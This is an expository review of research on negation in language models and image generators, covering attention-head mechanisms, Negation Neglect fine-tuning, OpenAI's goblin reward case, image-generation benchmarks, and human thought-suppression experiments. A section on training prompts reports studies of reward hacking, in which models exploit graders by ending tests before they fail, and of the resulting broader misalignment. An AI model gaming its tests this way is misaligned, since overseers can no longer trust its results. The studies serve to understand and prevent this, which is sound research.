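Yoon and colleagues examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B as it answered questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They found three changes when the question contained "not". Some attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, took less information from "Spain", the word that would have led to "Madrid". Other heads took more from "the capital of", which kept the answer a city. Certain neurons in the feed-forward networks promoted a favored alternative, such as "Paris".

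The same changes occurred when the model wrongly repeated "Madrid", but they were weaker. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model avoided the word, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. This agrees with Rana's finding that the model often responds to the negation, but too weakly.

Yoon and colleagues also intervened in cases where the model had repeated its answer. When they removed what the selected heads took from words like "Spain", the model still repeated itself 94.9% of the time. Doubling the change in the selected neurons reduced this to 58.6%. Intervening in the feed-forward networks therefore corrected more failures in Gemma, whereas in Qwen these networks were the main source of the push towards the forbidden word.

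The neurons also have a weakness. They promote much the same word in each category whatever the original answer was, so a model whose neurons promote "Paris" among capitals is less likely to avoid "Paris" when it should. Gemma changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when the promoted word differed from the original answer, but in only 34.2% when the two were the same.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions as prompts, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a ...", which models sometimes complete with "bird". Six models preferred the right answer to the wrong one in 92% to 97% of the prompts without a negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with one. Adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but, as in Qwen, the shift was often too small to put the right answer ahead.

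But Rana found that late attention pushes against the forbidden word, while Zhou and colleagues found that it promotes the wrong answer. When they switched off attention from a middle or late layer onwards, accuracy on the negated prompts rose in all six models, for example from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 57.6% to 65.4% in Qwen2.5. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because they chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy.

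The disagreement may come from differences between the prompts. "Bird" does not appear in "An animal that cannot fly is a ...", so attention can only pick up "fly" and its usual associations. Rana's instruction contains the forbidden word, and some attention heads lower a word's score because it has already appeared.

### Attention heads that suppress copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes such a head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word already in the text. The head, L10H7, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, so "war" scores highest.

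The head acts only when the model is about to output a word that is already in the context. To check that this is the head's main function, McDougall and colleagues disabled everything else it does and ran the model on ordinary web text. The remaining behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

A ban on "Paris" meets both conditions, since the model is about to say "Paris" and the instruction contains it. If Qwen has heads like this one, naming the word could help to suppress it, whatever effect "do not" has. That would fit the weak opposition from attention in Rana's figures and the many prompts in which the ban lowered the word's probability. But Rana did not examine individual heads, so the link is a guess. One test would be to replace the ban with a neutral sentence, such as "Paris is a word with five letters." If that lowered the probability of "Paris"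 about as much as the ban does, copy suppression would account for much of the ban's effect.

These heads do not seem to distinguish appropriate words from inappropriate ones. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examined the idea that they favor facts by blocking the copying of false statements from the prompt. It found signs that they have a limited ability to single out false statements, and considered whether they would block the copying of a true statement just as readily.

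Models also learn to copy before they learn to suppress copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked Pythia models through training. Their test sentences mention two people, such as Mary and John, then mention John again as he gives something away, and stop just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Early in training, the models favored the repeated name. A model with 160 million parameters chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, even as its overall text prediction kept improving. At a similar stage in a second model of that size, the attention head that would later suppress the repeated name gave it less than 1% of its attention. Transplanting the fully trained version of the corresponding head into early models of three sizes produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training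 would bring.

Copy suppression also makes experiments on models harder to interpret. If a researcher disables the heads that copy a word, the suppressing heads have nothing left to suppress, so they stop lowering the word's probability. The two changes partly cancel, and the copying heads look less important than they are. In a task that required GPT-2 Small to pick the right name, McDougall and colleagues traced 39% of this compensation to two suppressing heads. The same could happen when someone disables the parts of a model that make a forbidden word more likely.

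## What models learn from negations in their training data

A negation in the training data can change a model's weights, and so every later answer, whereas one in a prompt affects only the current answer. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) studied this through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of texts. Their texts described an event and warned that it had never happened, but the fine-tuned models usually reported it as real.

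*Believe It or Not* (2025), an earlier study, found something similar on a smaller scale. It put a disclaimer at the top of invented documents, stating that they were meant to make language models believe something false. The disclaimer lowered belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones.

### Documents that deny their own content

Mayne and colleagues invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. Before and after each document, they added several sentences saying that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. In a stricter version, they also put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

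To measure belief, the researchers asked 50 questions per claim. The questions were of four types, including open-ended questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, and questions to check that the model had not just memorized a phrase. The table gives the average share of answers from the large Chinese model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
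| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

Training on the plain documents raised belief by 89.9 points, and the warnings reduced that increase by only 3.8 points, or about 4%. The stricter version did no better. The effect also appeared in the three other models tested: Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen.

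The second row shows that the model can interpret the warnings, because it mostly rejects the claim when the same documents are in its prompt. The problem arises when the model learns from the documents in training, so Negation Neglect does not explain why a chatbot says "Paris" after a user has told it not to.

The wording of the negation also matters greatly. For two claims, Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents that put the negation inside the statement, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". After training, belief in the claim was 0% in one case and 7% in the other.

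The 7% came from a claim about an invented man, Brennan Holloway, whom the documents repeatedly described as not a dentist. The model correctly wrote that he was not one in open-ended answers, but sometimes wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in his profession. Mayne and colleagues suspected that the documents had led the model to associate the name with the profession. They repeated the training without teaching the model to predict words about dentistry, and the rate fell to 1.6%. This is fairly good evidence that a negated word can leave an association behind, but the effect is small, and the model had no other information about Holloway that could compete with the association.

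Including corrections helped only partly. When the documents also gave the correct fact, such as Noah Lyles being the real winner, belief in the false claims averaged 39.9%. Other kinds of label were as ineffective as the warnings. In the smaller Qwen model, average belief rose from 12.0% to above 97% after training on documents that, for example, called the claim fictional or gave it a 3% chance of being true.

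### Why the warnings have so little effect

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token in the text more probable. The penalty for a token, called its loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The gold medal went to Ed Sheeran", and the model gives his name a probability of 0.1%, for a loss of 6.9. Raising the probability to 90% cuts the loss to 0.1, whether or not a warning precedes the sentence. From "Ed Sheeran did not win", by contrast, the model learns to predict "did not" after his name.

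A model could reduce the loss by learning either that Sheeran won or that documents with these warnings say he won. If it learned only the second, it would still answer ordinary questions correctly. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can learn in this second way, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

In the first phase, the researchers trained the smaller Qwen on the documents with repeated warnings and on answers to 150 questions about the claim. These answers came from the original model, so they denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while still rejecting the claim. Its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as in training without the answers. In the second phase, the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents alone, and the model's belief in the claim rose quickly.

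Both solutions therefore fit the documents equally well, but ordinary training moves towards the one in which the claim is true. Mayne and colleagues call this an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to settle on one solution when the data allow several. They do not establish where the bias comes from, so their explanation is only partial.

In a short additional experiment, researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model to produce the whole document as its reply, without training it to predict the paragraph itself. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. A likely reason is that the model could take the claim from the message, so training did not have to store it in the weights.

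### Objections to the result

Several readers of Negation Neglect objected that if models ignored such labels throughout their training, they should treat Harry Potter as a real person. Mayne and colleagues replied that many other documents plainly describe the character as fictional. They had also trained models on an even mixture of documents that supported a claim and documents that directly stated it was false, and belief in the more egregious claims ended near 0%. The reply is reasonable, but it also limits the finding, because the very high rates come from training in which nearly everything the model reads about an event, apart from the warnings, says that it happened. Ordinary training data often also contain direct statements of the truth.

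The training method might also matter. Mayne and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. They got the same result with larger matrices, up to the limit of their training service, but did not try training all the weights. Ivanov points out that the documents with repeated warnings had a weaker effect after fewer training steps. Ivanov also expects somewhat smaller effects when others reproduce the study, as often happens with first results.

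Another possibility is that the format is unfamiliar. Few documents on the internet contain repeated warnings that their own content is false, just as few image captions mention what is absent from the picture, so models may never have learned what to do with such warnings. Mayne and colleagues find this plausible, but their small attempt to teach a model the format had mixed or negative results. An independent experimenter, gabeorosan, at first found that more familiar labels, such as naming a known fiction writer as the document's author, worked better. The experiment covered only one claim, and gabeorosan later attributed the improvement largely to differences in phrasing.

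The models learned correctly from documents insisting that Sheeran "did not win". This counts against some readers' suggestion that the models might have been sensibly treating a long, heated denial as grounds for suspicion, because the same reasoning would apply just as much to these documents.

Retracted scientific papers, which often stay online with a notice at the top, may be the clearest case outside the laboratory. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found that some models repeated a retracted paper's findings, yet identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. The models could also have learned the findings from copies published before the retraction, so these tests do not establish that models learn such findings despite the notice.

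### Examples of behavior labelled as bad

Mayne and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained on examples of what it should not do. They generated conversations in which an assistant behaves badly and put a warning before each one that the model should not respond this way. After training on these conversations, Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehaved about as often as a model trained on the same conversations without the warnings. The effect was strongest on questions similar to the training conversations, and it did not appear in every model.

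The warnings may have helped somewhat. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, an essay that compares this result with other training methods, describes the model as misbehaving less than one trained on unlabelled bad examples but more than one trained on good examples. Even so, a warning alone is a poor safeguard. These conversations were plain text for the model to predict, whereas a model trained to comply with prohibitions practices giving acceptable answers.

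### The goblins in OpenAI's models

The best-documented product case began with a reward rather than a negation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began habitually mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. As with the warnings in Negation Neglect, a condition present during training did not limit what the models learned.

OpenAI first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

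The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. A reward signal is a score that determines which outputs training reinforces. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this one tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. According to OpenAI, the style carried over to other prompts and then reinforced itself, because the models mentioned goblins more often and some of their outputs became training examples for later models. The company found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

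OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. When employees noticed that the model often mentioned goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, the company added a rule to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the rule appears twice. It bans goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

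OpenAI does not report whether the prohibition worked, and it gives no rates for creature words in Codex with and without the rule. It reports that GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had, even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. Those figures describe overall use and do not isolate the rule's effect.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports a small outside test with ten answers per model and condition. Asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times without the Codex prompt and never with it. Asked for a creature that starts with "G", GPT-5.4 never answered "goblin" without the prompt and did so three times with it. That increase could easily be chance, and a creature is relevant when the user asks for one. GPT-5.5, the model the rule was written for, never answered "goblin" to either question, with or without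 the prompt, so the rule had nothing to suppress. The prompt also contains thousands of other words, any of which could have changed the answers.

User complaints are also inconclusive. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) lists eight goblin remarks from one conversation about a presentation. They came from ChatGPT rather than Codex, so they do not test the Codex rule. The writer then added "don't mention goblins" to his own ChatGPT settings but did not report the result.

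The case shows why someone might need a prohibition. It can go into a prompt immediately, while a fix in training may have to wait for the next model. The case also fits the view of Basmov and colleagues that programmers forbid what models already tend to do. But it cannot show whether naming goblins made Codex mention them less or more often. OpenAI published a command that removes the goblin rule from Codex, so someone could easily test this by giving Codex the same few hundred coding tasks with and without the rule and counting how often it mentions creatures.

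### Training prompts that forbid or permit cheating

Training prompts can also contain prohibitions, which can have unwanted effects when the reward favors breaking them. The main evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, for example by writing a program that ends the tests before they can fail. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. If the prompt forbids hacking but the grader rewards it, training reinforces disobedience.

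MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied reward hacking during reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, they found that telling a model not to hack delayed the hacking but increased misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive behavior on other tasks. Permitting the hacks could prevent this misalignment. Inoculation prompting means adding such permission to training prompts and leaving it out afterwards.

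In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) suggest that this can work because, when a prompt already makes a model cheat, training puts little pressure on it to cheat in general. They fine-tuned models on flawed examples, such as programs that cheat on tests, and added an instruction to cheat to each training prompt. When the instruction was removed after training, these models cheated less than models trained in the usual way, and they had still learned to program. The experiment in which Mayne and colleagues put the false claim in the user's message may have worked for the same reason.

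Attempts to reproduce the harm from prohibitions have given less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained the open model Olmo-7B with six versions of the prompt, one run each. It learned to hack under all of them, soonest when the prompt asked for hacking and latest when the prompt forbade it. Misalignment differed less clearly between prompts than in Anthropic's results. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* tested prohibitions during fine-tuning on ready-made examples of hacking and found no meaningful increase in misalignment. The results may differ because a model in reinforcement learning has to break the rule itself to get the reward, whereas in fine-tuning it copies answers that already break it.

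Permitting a behavior during training does not fully prevent it later either. In a test Ivanov cites, permission reduced later hacking from 79% to 37%, but the rate before training had been 0.2%. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes evidence that misalignment can return when a harmless prompt resembles the one used in training.

Still, permission in that test prevented about half of the increase in hacking, while the warnings in Negation Neglect prevented about 4% of the increase in belief. The two tests may measure different things. Labelling the training data might do little to stop a model from learning the exact content but more to keep that content from affecting its behavior elsewhere. This would fit the experiment with labelled conversations, where the bad behavior was strongest on questions close to the training examples. If so, a model trained on insecure code with permission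 to write it would become about as good at writing such code as one trained without permission.

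## Tests of negation in image generators

Early tests of negation in image generators were small. Gautam and colleagues recount that in 2024 Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman wrote a few hundred prompts about relations, numbers and negation, and tried them on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and another generator. The negated prompts failed most often, and no model reached 50% agreement from human judges.

Other researchers tested text encoders. Many generators use an encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. A CLIP model can therefore pick which of two captions better fits a picture. In *Know "No" Better* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues gave one such model photographs of faces with pairs of captions, such as "a photo of a person wearing glasses" and the same caption with "not". Across 40 facial attributes, it chose correctly 60.8% of the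 time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) presents NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples that include photographs, videos and medical images. Models often did no better than chance on it.

### How much a negation changes the picture

Gautam and colleagues tested the generators themselves on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, T2I-NSI, has about 760,000 pairs of prompts, nearly all written by one language model. In one pair, one prompt describes an ambulance on a rural highway and the other includes a statement that there is no ambulance. The researchers used three open generators, whose weights anyone can download, to make images for both prompts in about 152,000 pairs. They did the same with three closed generators for between 228 and 1,200 pairs.

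Three automatic checkers rate how clearly the target is present in each picture, from 0 to 1, and the benchmark uses the middle rating. The score is a difference:

score = target's presence under the positive prompt − its presence under the negated prompt

If the ambulance is rated 0.90 in the first picture and 0.20 in the second, the score is 0.70. A generator that drew every target on request and always left it out when told to would score close to 1. The open generators scored between 0.020 and 0.038, with FLUX.2 the highest. FLUX.2's targets had an average rating of about 0.65 when the prompt asked for them, so they still averaged about 0.61 when the prompt ruled them out. Two closed generators, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, scored about 0.09. The third, Midjourney v7, scored 0.027, within the range of the open generators.

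These scores are too low to take literally, because two of the three checkers hardly responded to the negation. A CLIP model rated most pictures between 0.58 and 0.63, and an object detector's average ratings barely changed. Nearly all of the measured difference came from the third checker, a model that answers questions about a picture. Because the score is based on the middle of the three ratings, it can hide a complete success. Suppose CLIP gives both pictures 0.60 and the detector gives both 0.70, while the question-answering model goes from 0.95 to 0.05. The middle rating falls only from 0.70 to 0.60, for a score of 0.10.

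Human judges are a better guide than the checkers. Nine people rated pictures by FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 for 300 of the pairs, and they judged the target still visible in 87.3% of the negated pictures. The checkers' figure was close, at 85.3%, but Gautam and colleagues chose the cutoff for "visible" after inspecting the results, so the match is weaker evidence that the checkers are reliable. Under the original, stricter cutoff for absence, the people judged the target gone in 8.2% of cases and the checkers in 1.0%.

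The people and the checkers often rated individual pairs differently. When Gautam and colleagues sorted the pairs into categories such as "success" and "always present", the two sets of ratings led to the same category only 42% of the time, hardly better than chance. The people also often disagreed with one another. We can be fairly confident that these generators usually leave the target in the picture, but we can't safely read a score of 0.04 as a success rate of 4%.

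Inversion, in which the target appears only when the prompt rules it out, was very rare. The checkers found 5 cases among about 456,000. This count is weak evidence by itself, because a case could count only if the target was rated below 0.3 when the prompt requested it, and fewer than 1% of pairs had such a low rating. But the human judges also found inversion in only 3 of 600 cases.

### Cups that should not be red

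*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) negates the properties and positions of objects rather than their presence. A prompt might ask for "a non-red cup" or a backpack that is not above a parking meter. The picture fails if the cup or backpack is missing, so a generator can't pass by leaving the object out. Each of the 4,800 prompts contains up to two positive and two negated statements. Eleven configurations of open generators each produced four pictures per prompt, or 211,200 in total.

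A program locates the objects and applies a fixed rule to each statement. On 600 human-labeled pictures, it agreed with the majority label about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for negated statements, both for the program and among the annotators, but these results are still much easier to interpret than T2I-NSI scores.

When the prompt contained a single statement, nine of the eleven configurations did worse if that statement was negated, by 22.7 points on average. The size of the change depended on what the statement was about. The table shows averages across all eleven configurations.

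| Subject of the statement | Change in accuracy when negated |
|---|---|
| Color | −53.7 points |
| Material | −17.0 points |
| Relative size | −16.6 points |
| Direction (left, right, above, below) | −14.6 points |
| Distance (near, far) | −2.6 points |
| Depth (in front, behind) | +2.3 points |

Accuracy on color fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. A generator that ignored "non-" would draw a red cup for both prompts, so if it scored 85.0% on the first, it could score at most 15.0% on the second. The negation therefore seems to have changed the color in some pictures, but most were still wrong.

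The improvement on depth comes mostly from the scoring. When the scoring program can't determine which object is in front, it marks a positive statement as failed but a negated one as passed. This accounts for more than half of the passes on negated depth statements.

Some generators were also exceptions, scoring no worse on negated statements than on positive ones. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, scored about 44% on negated statements and 36% on positive ones. Janus-Pro-7B scored 55% on both, while FLUX.2-klein-9B fell from 72.8% on positive statements to 29.0% on negated ones. A generator that often fails to draw what the prompt names will also draw it less often when told to leave it out, so Stable Diffusion 1.5's higher score on negated statements doesn't show that it handles negation well. Similarly, a less knowledgeable language model can score higher on negated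 questions.

Across the benchmark, 41.5% of the failed statements were negated ones where the generators drew the property or position the prompt had ruled out. Since half of all statements are negated, this happened for about 49% of the negated statements.

Like T2I-NSI, NegT2IBench lacks a no-mention baseline, so it can't show backfire either. One of its prompts is for "a non-brown orange". If a generator produces a brown orange, the wording almost certainly caused it. But if a prompt for a non-wooden bench produces a wooden one, the generator might have made the bench wooden even if the prompt hadn't mentioned wood. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave the control for future work.

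### Blanking out the forbidden word

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) nearly provide this control in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*. Their benchmark includes 200 prompts that rule out an object, such as a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene". They also replaced the object's name with a blank, generated new pictures and counted how often the object still appeared. Claude Opus 5, a language model that can examine images, labelled the pictures. In a test on pictures of this type, its labels all matched the agreed human labels.

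The table also includes results for 62 prompts that real users had written, most of which ruled out a feature of the subject.

| Generator | Object forbidden | Name blanked out | Forbidden in real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 (closed) | 2% | 2% | 28% |
| Ideogram v3 (closed) | 8% | 2% | 55% |
| Nano Banana (closed) | 12% | 3% | 38% |
| SD3.5-Medium | 34% | 0% | 69% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 2% | 70% |
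| OmniGen2 | 51% | 1% | 67% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 1% | 72% |
| SD3.5-Large | 64% | 1% | 70% |

In the five open generators, forbidding the object raised its frequency from at most 2% to between 34% and 64%, with a margin of error of about 12 points on the higher figures. This is strong evidence of backfire. The blank is an imperfect no-mention baseline because the edited prompt still contains "no" followed by a gap, but that seems unlikely to have removed horses from bathroom images that would otherwise have included them.

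In Rana's experiment on a language model, by contrast, a ban usually did not make the forbidden word more likely. The choice of what to forbid may explain part of the difference. Horses are so rare in pictures of bathrooms that a ban could hardly make them rarer, whereas many of Rana's forbidden words were the expected answer. Forbidding an object that is common in a scene, such as a lamp on a desk, might produce a much smaller increase, or none.

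T2I-NSI has no such baseline, so given this result, some of what Gautam and colleagues call under-suppression may be backfire.

With the real users' prompts, even the closed generators often drew what the prompt had forbidden. Typical prompts asked for a character without a nose or for shoes without laces, and a generator would probably draw the nose or the laces by default. Huang and colleagues did not blank out the words in these prompts, so the failures could be under-suppression rather than backfire. The reported failure rates are also probably somewhat too high, since the average across all eight generators fell from 60% to 51% after people checked some of the labels.

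Only 62 of the 10,000 prompts that Huang and colleagues drew at random from two public collections ruled something out. People may have learned that ruling things out doesn't work, or they may put unwanted objects in a separate negative prompt.

Adding an explicit ban did not help the open generators either. Huang and colleagues took prompts that name an object only as a comparison, such as a coach "as fierce as a tiger", and added a sentence saying that no tiger should appear in the image. The share of images showing the named object fell from 57% to 8% for GPT-Image-1.5 but rose from 54% to 66% for the open generators. The 54% figure comes from a smaller sample, so the increase is less certain than the lack of improvement.

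### Prompt rewriting and newer generators

Closed generators may do better largely because a language model first rewrites the user's prompt. To test the effect of rewriting, Huang and colleagues passed their prompts through two rewriters and gave the output to the open generators. In 95% of the prompts that ruled out an object, Ideogram's rewriter removed the object's name. After rewriting, the object appeared in 7% to 11% of pictures, depending on the generator, down from 34% to 64%.

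The prompt rewriter made for Qwen-Image nearly always kept the unwanted object's name and restated that the object must be absent. Its rewrites helped four of the five open generators, in some cases a lot, but in Qwen-Image itself the object appeared more often, 81% of the time instead of 64%.

When a rewriter had removed the object's name from the prompt, the open generators almost never drew the object. This result excludes eight prompts in which the object normally belongs in the scene, such as a keyboard beside a laptop. Together with the results from the blanked-out prompts, it shows that the word's presence causes most of these failures.

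Prompt rewriting may not account for the whole advantage. OpenAI doesn't reveal the rewritten prompts for GPT-Image-1.5, so outsiders can't tell whether the generator follows negations or never receives them.

*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested two newer closed generators, GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and two open ones. Its prompts describe simple scenes of colored cubes, spheres and cylinders and set rules for them, some of them negative, such as a ban on spheres. The best generator satisfied 98% of rules about single objects but only 53% of complex conditional rules about several objects. Its accuracy fell from 84% with one rule in the prompt to 20% with several. These results show that even new generators have trouble with strict requirements, but they combine positive and negative rules, so they do not isolate the effect of negation.

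### Captions rarely mention what is absent

The most common explanation for these failures starts with the training data. Captions typically refer to what a picture shows, as *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) points out. Park and colleagues found that only 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 414 million captioned images, contain a negation. Many of these negations don't describe something missing from the picture, as in "How to change a car battery WITHOUT losing settings", so captions that name a visibly absent object must be rarer still.

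In such captions, the word "horse" nearly always accompanies a picture of a horse, so a model trained on them could treat "no horse" as "horse" with almost no increase in training error. The LAION figure is only a rough guide to current generators, though, because developers may have trained them on other captions.

Some results from T2I-NSI fit this explanation. FLUX.2 scored 0.058 when the prompt replaced a word with its opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and 0.027 when it used a word such as "no" or "not". Dirt is visible, so ordinary captions mention it. However, the automatic checkers may also recognize some kinds of target better than others.

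Retraining provides more direct evidence. Park and colleagues used language models to write 229,000 captions containing negations, many of which name a plausible object that is missing from the picture. They trained CLIP's text encoder on these captions to produce NegationCLIP. One version's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 79.6% on a test of choosing between a caption stating that an object is present and one stating that it is absent. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, training on millions of artificial negated captions also raised CLIP models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 28%.

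*Not Just What's There* (2026) objects that this kind of training overwrites what the encoder has already learned and could make it worse at other tasks. NegationCLIP's scores for recognizing ordinary objects show little sign of this, changing by about one point or less in each version. But the encoder improved only moderately, and none of these results show that better data would fix a generator.

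*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of how generators handle negation, counting and spatial relations, instead attributes the failures to their design. It argues that developers optimize generators to produce plausible pictures, which makes them poorly suited to following exact logical rules. Both explanations could be true, and the tests described here cannot distinguish between them, because no one has trained a generator of the usual design on large numbers of negated captions and compared it with an ordinary one.

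### Whether the encoder or the generator loses the negation

An image generator can follow a negation only if the text encoder preserves it, and CLIP's poor results on negated captions suggest that the encoder often doesn't. Those results are only limited evidence, because the tests use one vector to summarize each caption, whereas a generator usually receives a vector for every token.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the vector for a forbidden word encodes that the word was negated. They trained a simple classifier to tell "with no book in sight" from "with a book in sight" using only the vector for "book". On prompts of this type, it was right 95% to 100% of the time for all four encoders they tested, including two CLIP encoders. So information about the negation reaches the generator. However, the classifier may only have detected that "no" came before "book", which would not require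 the vector to represent a scene without the book.

Qwen-Image offers a better test because its encoder is a language model that can answer questions. Huang and colleagues asked this encoder whether a particular object would be visible in a picture that matched the prompt. It correctly answered "no" for every prompt that ruled out the object, yet Qwen-Image drew the object in 64% of pictures. The encoder also wrongly answered "no" for 24% of prompts that requested the object, so a bias towards "no" may have contributed to its perfect score. Even so, the results suggest that the problem lies in the generator, where the negation has too little effect.

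Attention inside the generator is consistent with that view. In three open generators, the forbidden word received 79% to 85% as much attention from the picture as the same word did in a prompt that requested the object. Huang and colleagues also note that words such as "no" received less attention than ordinary words. That may have little to do with negation, because the words that replaced them in the positive prompts, such as "with", received similarly little. More attention to "horse" could be either a cause or a result of drawing a horse, since the part of the picture where the horse is forming would attend to that word.

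In a more direct experiment, Park and colleagues replaced the encoder in two versions of Stable Diffusion with NegationCLIP, without retraining the rest of the generator. They counted a picture as correct if it contained the subject and left out what the prompt negated. With 107 prompts and five pictures for each, the share of correct pictures rose from 29.5% to 44.9% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 30.8% to 42.1% in SDXL.

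The size of this gain is uncertain because a model called mPLUG judged the pictures. When Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight such judges with human labels, mPLUG came last by a wide margin. A poor judge adds noise, but there is no obvious reason its errors would favor one encoder, so some of the improvement is probably real.

Elfatairy and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same replacement. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, NegationCLIP raised overall accuracy on NegT2IBench from 14.5% to 14.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. On prompts with a single negated statement, where a better encoder should help most, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 44.3%. They conclude that progress will probably require training generators on negations, and that a new encoder or a negative prompt is unlikely to be enough.

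That comparison has a flaw, which they point out. The original generator ran with a classifier-free guidance scale of 9.0 and the modified one with 7.5. The lower scale made the modified generator follow its prompts less closely, which could have hidden a benefit. The prompts also differ between the two studies. Park and colleagues included missing objects, as in "a street with no lights", while NegT2IBench only negates colors, materials and relations between objects that must stay in the picture. A new encoder might help a generator leave something out without helping it choose another color for a cup.

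## Experiments on suppressing thoughts in people

Psychologists have tested whether suppressing a thought makes people have it more often, much as some image generators drew horses because the prompt included an instruction not to. They have looked for two effects. In immediate enhancement, people think of the target more often while suppressing it than people who are not suppressing it. In rebound, they think of it more often afterwards. Neither effect has proved to be a general rule, although many people believe that anyone who tries not to think of a white bear will think of one. A separate line of experiments suggests that suppression can make people forget the target.

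### The white bear and the red Volkswagen

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, asked 34 students to sit alone and say whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. After a practice period, half of the students spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of one. They then spent five minutes trying to think of one, still ringing the bell. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. The table gives the average number of white bear thoughts per period, counting both bell rings and spoken mentions.

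| Group | While suppressing | While trying to think of the bear |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Suppressed second | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Students reported thinking of the bear more than once a minute while trying to avoid it, usually when they had finished a sentence and fallen silent. The right-hand column shows the rebound. Students who had already tried to suppress the thought reported it about 22 times, compared with 16 for those who had not. These students also rang the bell more and more often over the five minutes, while in every other period the ringing slowed.

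Everyone in the experiment had heard about the bear, so it had no counterpart to the no-mention baseline. The instructions surely did put the bear in the students' minds, since students who hadn't heard about it would hardly have thought of one in five minutes. But immediate enhancement requires that people suppressing the thought have it more often than people who have also heard about the bear and are not suppressing it. The only group not suppressing the thought was trying to think of the bear, and it reported 16 thoughts in the first five minutes, against 6 in the suppressing group.

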